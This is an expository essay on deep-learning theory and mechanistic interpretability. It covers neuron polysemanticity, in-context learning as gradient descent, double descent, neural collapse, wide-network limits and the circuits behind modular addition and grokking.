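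Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tools and definitions of success differ. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job.

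Earlier studies mostly measured what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also measured what the neuron contributes. Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to John the Gospel writer. In both contexts it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

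That counts against superposition as well as the older measure. In the absolute-value network, a mixed neuron feeds the outputs of several unrelated features whenever it fires, and another neuron has to suppress the wrong output. Real neurons seem to do little of this. They do fire on unrelated inputs, but many of them have only one effect when they fire, so a good part of the puzzle disappears.

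Other 2026 papers report similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role that mattered far more than any other, though the paper describes some as "genuinely polysemantic".

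The 92.2% comes from a single mixture-of-experts model. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that such models should have less superposition than others, so finding clean neurons in one doesn't count much against their view. (Cammarata does report similar results for ordinary models.) Replying to both papers in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This makes large models look less tidy, but it doesn't show that their neurons mix unrelated concepts. The group has not yet published its own test of the 90% figure.

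In the toy model, sparse features and a ReLU are still enough to produce superposition, and a reader can check the two-feature case on paper. But most of the case that superposition is why real neurons look polysemantic is gone. For InceptionV1, almost none of it remains, and one of the two interesting matches is lost too, since Cammarata traces the messy late layers to weak tools and faults in the architecture.

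Unlike a layer of neurons, the residual stream has no ReLU of its own and no special directions, so it more closely resembles the first toy network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model may therefore be right about the residual stream, even though it wasn't famous for explaining that part of the network.

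### In-context learning as gradient descent

In in-context learning, a language model is given a few worked examples in its prompt and can often handle a new case of the same task, although none of its parameters change. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model is in effect training a small predictor inside itself as it processes the prompt.

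They began with a construction. Suppose that the prompt holds $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$. A linear predictor that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on those pairs, with learning rate $\eta$, gives the answer

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt, can compute this gradient step exactly. Each position collects information from the others in proportion to how well they match it. If $x_i \cdot x$ is the match and $y_i$ is the information, the weighted sum is the gradient step, up to a constant factor. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the matches are 3 and 6, and the weighted sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. Multiplying by the learning rate, here 0.4, and dividing by the number of pairs gives 6, the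 right answer for a rule that doubles its input.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on thousands of random linear problems. A single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions) learned to behave almost exactly like one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate, both in its predictions and in how they changed with the input. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

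Even in the toy setting, though, it is somewhat uncertain which algorithm transformers learn. In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained standard transformers on linear regression and found that their progress from layer to layer followed Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. One middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this progress.

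The construction also implies that the order of the examples in the prompt shouldn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. In real language models, the order matters a great deal. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested four examples in all 24 possible orders and found that the order alone could change a model's accuracy from near the best known to chance level. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time does depend on their order, but when Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) also compared such versions with language models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, the sensitivity to order still didn't match.

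Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters trained on ordinary text. They either put examples in the prompt or used the same examples to update the model by gradient descent, and compared each version's accuracy and most probable tokens. The two procedures changed the model's output differently, by an amount that depended on the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues also noted that the toy transformers were trained only on in-context regression, whereas LLaMA acquired in-context learning from text, and that the constructed weights are mostly zeros, unlike LLaMA's.

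Other researchers had found better agreement. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, compared the two procedures in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and reported that they affect the model in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reran this kind of comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and added a missing control, an untrained model. The untrained model can't learn from a prompt, yet it got comparable similarity scores, so those scores aren't evidence that the two procedures work alike.

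The negative results don't all test the same claim. Shen and colleagues compared prompting with gradient descent on the language model's own parameters, which is close to what Dai and colleagues had claimed. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction runs gradient descent on a small linear predictor inside the model, and a model could do that without behaving as if it had been fine-tuned. The LLaMA comparison doesn't rule out this narrower claim, but the order of the examples is a problem for both claims, and behaviour alone probably won't show whether the narrower one is true.

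### The information bottleneck

Sometimes a toy model fails one step earlier, when somebody varies an assumption. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on a task with 12 binary inputs and estimated how much information each hidden layer carried about the input. The estimate first rose and then fell slowly for most of training. They called the fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and proposed that compression is why deep networks generalise.

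Their networks used tanh, an activation function that flattens out near −1 and 1. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with ReLU, which is more common in practice. The compression phase disappeared, and the networks could still generalise. With tanh, compression also occurred under gradient descent without randomness.

The cause was largely the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information. They sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins between −1 and 1. A unit whose activity is spread evenly over the bins carries about 4.9 bits. As the weights grow during training, tanh pushes the activity towards −1 and 1, and once all of it falls in the two outermost bins, the unit carries at most 1 bit. ReLU has no upper bound where activity can pile up.

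Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that ReLU networks do compress when the information is estimated properly. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues partly explained the disagreement in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In a network without noise, the true information typically doesn't change during training, so the binned estimates must have been measuring something else. They traced this to clustering, in which inputs of the same class end up with similar activity. Clustering is real and may well be worth explaining, but it isn't the loss of information that the theory was about.

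## Deriving the phenomenon in a setting that can be solved

An analytic derivation covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, while a toy model shows a phenomenon only for the sizes, datasets and random seeds that somebody has run. For the footbridge, the equation gave the number of walkers at which the sway begins, which the metronomes could not provide. So we can learn from a derivation which assumptions the effect follows from, how large it is and where it stops. But the result may hold only for the simplified network that theorists could solve.

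### Double descent in linear regression

For linear regression, theorists can calculate the whole double descent curve. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) starts with the simplest version, in which each of $n$ training examples has $p$ independent features with equal variance. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The signal $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\gamma = p/n$ is the number of parameters per example.

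The model fits its coefficients by least squares. When $\gamma$ is above 1, it uses the standard choice among the perfect fits, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution, so this choice isn't artificial.

The excess risk is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for a new input and the correct, noise-free answer. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $\gamma$ held fixed, it approaches

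$$R(\gamma) = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for } \gamma < 1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{for } \gamma > 1. \end{cases}$$

With $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5. The fitted models do as follows:

| Parameters per example, γ | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess risk |
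|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The peak comes from the noise. When there are almost as many coefficients as examples, some combination of the features hardly varies in the training data, but the model still has to include a coefficient for it. If the combination varies by only 0.1 and the noise has shifted the labels by 1, the coefficient has to be wrong by 10 to fit that shift. In new data the combination varies by a normal amount, so the wrong coefficient causes a large error. At exactly $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives an infinite risk.

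Past the threshold, extra features allow smaller coefficients, as they did for Belkin and colleagues' curve through ten points. The sum of the squared coefficients falls from about 14.5 at $\gamma = 1.1$ to 3.5 at $\gamma = 2$, and the noise adds less error. But the fitted coefficient vector lies in the span of the training inputs, which covers only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions. The model therefore captures a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the signal on average, or half of it at $\gamma = 2$.

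This derivation gives the peak and the second fall, but not the claim that the largest models do best. Past the peak, the risk falls to a minimum of about 3.47 at $\gamma \approx 1.81$, then climbs back towards 5 as $\gamma$ increases further. Every model with $\gamma$ below about 0.78 has lower risk than that minimum. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, every model past the threshold does worse than always predicting zero.

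Large models do badly here because the calculation assumes that a model's features, however few, contain all the information about the label. Adding features then only spreads the same signal more thinly. Hastie and colleagues changed this assumption in two ways.

They first let the label depend on features that the model doesn't have, and assumed that the missing share of the signal shrinks like $(1+\gamma)^{-a}$ as the model grows. For $r^2 = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $a = 1$, no model below the threshold beats always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 5. The best model has between five and six parameters per example, so the minimum does lie past the peak. But its excess risk is still about 4.6, and larger models do worse.

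The more convincing change is to relate the features to one another through a few hidden variables. The label depends on these variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, so adding features averages out the measurement noise. The risk then falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, as people expect of neural networks. The fitting method is the same as before, so the advantage of large models comes from the structure of the data. With independent features, a well-tuned penalty on the coefficients always beats having none, but with hidden variables and a very large model, it is best to have no penalty.

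The formulas are exact only in the limit, so Hastie and colleagues compared them with simulated regressions on as few as 200 examples, and the results matched the formulas closely. They also passed the inputs through a layer of neurons with random weights and fitted the regression to its outputs. They proved that, for a suitable activation function, the risk is the same as with independent features. This brings the calculation closer to a neural network, although the weights in that layer are never trained.

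### The geometry of neural collapse

Neural collapse is about what a network does learn. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, using three families of networks. They continued training long after the networks had labelled practically every training image correctly. They then examined the last-layer features, the list of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer turns them into one score per class. Four regularities emerged:

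- The features of all the training images in a class converged to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice came down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For any number of classes $C$, if the $C$ vectors have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$. A squared length can't be negative, so $q$ can't be lower than $-1/(C-1)$. Vectors measured from their common centre add up to zero, so they reach that limit. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees.

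Papyan and colleagues also proved that once the features have collapsed to equally spaced class means, the best final layer must line up with those means and assign each input to the class with the nearest mean. Only the collapse and the equal spacing then remain to be explained.

### Treating the features as free variables

Most derivations use a simplification that Mixon and colleagues introduced in 2020, the unconstrained features model. It drops every layer except the last and treats the features $h_i$ of each image as numbers that training can set directly. In a common version, the problem is to minimise

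$$\sum_i \ell(W h_i,\, y_i) \;+\; \lambda_W \lVert W\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_h \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $W$ is the final layer's weights, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the two penalties keep the weights and features from growing without limit.

For any fixed $W$, finding the best features is the same problem for every image in a class. With the usual loss functions and a penalty on the length of the features, that problem has a single solution, so all the images in the class collapse to the same features.

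The spacing follows from the limit on length. A class's score is the product $w \cdot h$, which for given lengths is largest when the weights point the same way as the features. The loss falls as the gap between the correct score and the others grows. If all the vectors have length 1 and there are $C$ classes, the gap is 1 when the classes are perpendicular and $1 + 1/(C-1)$ in the simplex arrangement (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). For three classes, the simplex gap is 1.5. A full proof also has to rule out lopsided arrangements, which theorists have done for several loss functions.

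In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that later theory had explained the geometry as the natural energy-minimising configuration, given a standard loss and a little weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). The derivation is correct under its stated assumptions, but it doesn't use the images, so it gives the same answer whether photographs are labelled correctly or at random. It also doesn't show that a real network, which must produce all its features with one shared set of weights, can give every image the features the solution requires. Finally, the calculation penalises the features directly, whereas real training penalises the weights that produce them.

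### Deriving collapse from the whole network

Several groups have since tried to derive the collapse in models that include the missing layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that as networks of these two kinds get deeper, their best solutions approach those of the free-features model. A simplified example with a single number illustrates why. Each layer of a residual network adds a small change to its input, so let every layer multiply the number by $1 + x$. Multiplying it by $e^a$ over $L$ layers requires $x$ to be about $a/L$, which makes the weight penalty proportional to $L \times (a/L)^2 = a^2/L$. For $a = 1$, that is 0.1 with ten layers and 0.01 with a hundred. A deep enough network can therefore move each image's features to the ideal place with almost no weight penalty.

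This is the strongest defence of the simplification because it derives what the simplification assumes, but it has two gaps. First, the theorem describes the best possible parameters, and gradient descent may not find them. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with between 2 and 34 blocks, and the collapse became tighter with depth, so training seems to get close enough in those cases. Second, the argument depends on the design of the layers. If each block contains two weight matrices in a row, as is common in practice, both must have size $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the total penalty no longer shrinks with depth. The proof then works only if the penalty on all but the last layer gets weaker as the network gets deeper. With a constant penalty, some datasets don't produce full collapse, and how much collapse to expect is an open question.

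Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, had already analyzed gradient descent itself. In their proof, the training error first falls quickly until the network fits its labels almost exactly. Over a longer period, weight decay then balances the last few layers against each other, so that the features vary only in directions that the final layer uses. Any difference between the features of two images of the same class would then change the output, so because the outputs are nearly identical, the features must be too. This fits Papyan and colleagues' observation that the collapse continues long after the network has learned to label the training images.

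The conditions are demanding. The network has to end in at least two layers without an activation function, and its first layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). The proof for gradient descent covers only the collapse to one point per class. To derive the spacing and the alignment with the weights, Jacot and colleagues also had to assume that training ends near the best possible solution or stays stable at a large learning rate.

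Both results rely on weight decay, but neural collapse can occur without it. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) followed training without weight decay in a network with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. They assumed that inputs from the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs from different classes in broadly opposite ones. Early in training, the neurons turn towards particular classes, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, the features within each class gradually line up.

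The geometry they derived differs in two ways from the one Papyan and colleagues reported. Each class collapses onto a line instead of a point, so its images share a direction but not a length. The class means are also perpendicular, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This second difference is smaller than it looks, because Papyan and colleagues measured the means from their common centre, and perpendicular vectors of equal length form a simplex when measured that way. The first difference is real, and Min and colleagues attribute it to the limited power of a single hidden layer.

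By late 2025, theorists had derived neural collapse, or something close to it, for several kinds of whole networks. None of these results covers an ordinary network trained in the ordinary way, although the depth result comes close. Full collapse isn't expected in language models trained to predict text, because the same context can have many correct continuations.

Even a complete derivation would explain only the geometry. Papyan and colleagues suggested that the collapse helps networks to generalise, and in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network, test accuracy rose between the point of zero training error and the end of training. It fell in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports several settings in which more collapse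 on the training data was associated with worse test performance. Why deep networks generalise is a separate question, and the free-features model could hardly address it, since it contains no new images.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn no features

Sometimes theorists solve a problem by removing the very thing they wanted to understand. The best-known case is a limit in which networks become infinitely wide. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons:

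$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ keeps the output at a moderate size when the weights are random. Suppose training has to change the output by 1, and all the neurons contribute equally. Each neuron's term then has to change by only $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. As $N$ grows, the individual neurons stop changing noticeably, even though the network still learns to fit its data. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

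Because the parameters $\theta$ barely move from their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation becomes exact in the limit:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

In this limit, training is again linear regression, with the entries of the gradient as its features. For any architecture that has such a limit, theorists can calculate how training proceeds, where it ends and how well the result generalises. Hastie and colleagues cite this limit as the concrete link between their formula and neural networks.

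These results are correct, but in the lazy limit the hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation. Simon and colleagues note that lazy networks therefore often seem to need far more data than real networks do. The limit also explains neural collapse poorly, because collapse requires the features to change a lot. Jacot and colleagues cite Kothapalli and Tirer, who studied wide two-layer networks in this regime and got mostly negative results.

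The alternative is to replace $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $1/N$. Each neuron's term then has to change by about 1, however many neurons there are, so the features move even in an infinitely wide network. A finite network's settings, as well as its size, determine which of the two limits describes it. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

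The feature-learning limit is closer to what makes deep learning work, but it is much harder to solve. Theorists have no general solution like the one for the lazy limit. They do have exact results for special cases, such as random inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions, where networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than lazy ones. The lazy limit was a poor model of training from scratch, which is what most people wanted it to explain. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to it during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.

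### Checking whether a derivation transfers

The lazy limit reproduces double descent, so matching the shape of a curve is weak evidence that a derivation describes a real network. Quantitative predictions are harder to match by accident. For example, the regression formula implies that with $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the risk falls by about two thirds between $\gamma = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 2$. An experiment can contradict that even if it finds a peak in the right place. Súkeník and colleagues predict that the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Their measurements fall on roughly straight lines on log-log axes, which is consistent with a power law with some exponent. Comparing the slope with the predicted one would be a stricter test.

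Relaxing one assumption at a time also helps. Hastie and colleagues kept the fitting method and changed only the data, so we know that the data give large models their advantage. Min and colleagues changed several things at once, including the activation function, the depth and the penalty. Their result alone wouldn't show which change made the class means perpendicular. They can attribute it to the ReLU because somebody had already added only a ReLU to the free-features model and found perpendicular means there too.

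If a derivation uses a limit, it still has to be checked whether finite networks approach that limit. One test is to train the same network at widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and see whether the gap between measurement and formula keeps shrinking. A shrinking gap isn't quite enough, because the same network can approach either the lazy or the feature-learning limit, depending on how its output is scaled. The test also has to use the settings that practitioners use and measure the features as well as the loss.

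Much of the theory of large networks depends on passing this check. Simon and colleagues use the term "Discretization Hypothesis" for the common belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get any other way. The choice of limit also matters. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit its data perfectly, and the formula can't describe how performance improves with model size. Hastie and colleagues avoided this by letting the numbers of parameters and examples grow together. Without that choice, their curve would have no peak.

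## Finding the mechanism inside a trained network

To find out why a real network, rather than a simplified one, behaves as it does, researchers have to examine its internals and look for the parts that cause the behavior. The equivalent step in the footbridge example was filming the walkers' feet and handing out headphones.

Researchers now usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions an older alternative for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. In the 1990s, researchers sorted these networks' internal states into a few types and described the computation as moves between those types.

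### Propose, predict and intervene

Finding the mechanism takes four steps. Researchers propose a set of parts and say what each one does. They predict how the output will change if they remove a part or replace its value. They make the change and compare the result with the prediction. Finally, they remove everything else and check that the proposed parts can produce the behaviour on their own.

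An ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting that part's output to zero or to its average. Replacing the output with a value from another run is often more informative. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and someone proposes that a group of neurons holds the sum. They record those neurons' values while the network computes 3 + 4, then paste those values into a run on 20 + 30. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer 7. This tests whether the neurons hold the sum, while an ablation would show only that they affect the answer.

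A circuit is faithful if it gives the same outputs as the full network when the rest of the network is removed. It is complete if it includes every part the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary parts. Completeness is the hardest to check, because networks often have backup pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which ablations failed to change a model's behaviour because other pathways compensated. A circuit that leaves out these backups can look faithful until one of its own parts is removed. One check is therefore to remove the same part from both the circuit and the full network and see whether their outputs still match.

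### How a small transformer adds

The best-known example concerns grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

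The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It stores the number $a$ as the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. It then combines the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ with an identity from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

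and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

One circle would leave very little margin, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. This network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores, so the right answer gets 5. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another, so the best wrong answer gets only about 2.6 if all five circles count equally.

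Nanda and colleagues found the first signs of this in the weights. The table that turns each input number into internal values had significant content at only six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The map from the hidden neurons to the output used almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in its activity.

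Patterns like these are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't show that the network relies on them. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the neurons' output. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. When they kept only the ten directions of the neurons' output, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies also clearly hurt performance.

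This is good evidence that the circuit is faithful, that every frequency in it is needed, and that no backup can take over. A minor problem is that the loss fell when the researchers removed the rest of the network, so the circuit isn't an exact copy of the network. The loss probably fell because the removed part is mostly noise left over from training.

### What changes before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back through the training run and used two measures to track how much of the circuit was present at each point. For restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies in the network's output, so the loss falls as the circuit gets better at adding. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training pairs, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit rather than on memorised answers.

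For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming while test accuracy was still poor. Test loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. The change was far more gradual than the jump in accuracy, though not perfectly smooth, because restricted loss bends where grokking begins.

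This explains how the final network adds and why the jump is misleading about when it learned to. It doesn't fully explain why the network ends up with the general solution instead of a memorised one. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, because the finished circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. When they tested this by reducing weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation their networks didn't grok at all. So weight decay matters in these networks, but it may not be essential in general, since Thilak and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that grokking can occur without explicit regularisation.

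The circuit also doesn't explain why the general solution comes so late. The trigonometry gives no reason for it to take 10,000 passes rather than 1,000, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen. Their two measures don't help predict it, because they depend on a list of frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some were standard, while others had constant attention that couldn't respond to the inputs. Both kinds arranged the numbers on circles. The standard transformer that the researchers examined most closely then added angles as described above, a method they call the clock algorithm. Its constant-attention counterpart used a method that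 nobody had described before.

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, and attention makes this possible. A network without attention relies on its ReLUs, which are better suited to computing absolute values. The "pizza" algorithm needs only absolute values because it starts by averaging the two numbers' coordinates.

On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can add two numbers by finding the line nearest to their midpoint.

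Pairs on opposite sides of the face cause trouble. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for each possible answer $c$ reflect this weakness:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor, which shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues limited the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, so the circles compensate for one another at the distances where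 each fails. The standard transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

The researchers could switch a network sharply from one algorithm to the other by changing its width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circular representations.

Much of the evidence for the clock algorithm would fit the pizza algorithm just as well. Both put the numbers on circles and use a few frequencies, and removing those frequencies would break either one. A researcher who had considered only the clock could run many successful ablations on a pizza network without noticing the mistake.

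### Rival accounts of the same networks

Something similar happened with a harder kind of arithmetic. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied networks with one hidden layer that receive two rearrangements of five cards and have to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs.

Mathematicians can represent every rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. The weights did consist of combinations of matrix entries. However, the formula for the network's outputs explained only 59% of the variation in one network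 that rearranged five cards, compared with at least 95% in four networks that did a simpler task, addition modulo 113.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. On their account, each neuron checks a simple fact about the result, such as whether the card in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. A set of rearrangements that share such a fact is called a coset.

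In this example, the neuron adds two numbers. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in slot 5 to slot $i$, and the second moves the card in slot $j$ to slot 1. For $j$ from 1 to 5, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. For $i$, it receives the same numbers with the opposite sign. The two numbers cancel exactly when $i = j$, which is when the card from slot 5 ends up in slot 1. A positive total rules out that outcome, and a partner neuron with reversed signs does the same for negative totals. Knowing whether the card from each slot ends up in each other slot or stays put gives twenty-five facts, which are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

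More than 99% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' 228 networks followed cosets at least to some degree, and most did so almost exactly. Removing the neurons that didn't left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five cards. They then made several other changes to the networks, which were harmful or harmless as their account predicted. Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values lowered the loss further. They considered this "a very strange property" that they would not expect from matrix multiplication.

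Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use cosets, because 53 is prime and addition modulo a prime has no smaller groups to build them from. Yip and colleagues had already found that such networks use another method, in which a sum over neurons approximates an integral. The interventions nevertheless had much the same effects:

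| Intervention | Accuracy, rearranging five cards | Accuracy, adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute values lowered the loss here too, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues had made correct predictions, but somebody with a different account would have made them too. Their interventions could have ruled out the coset account, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

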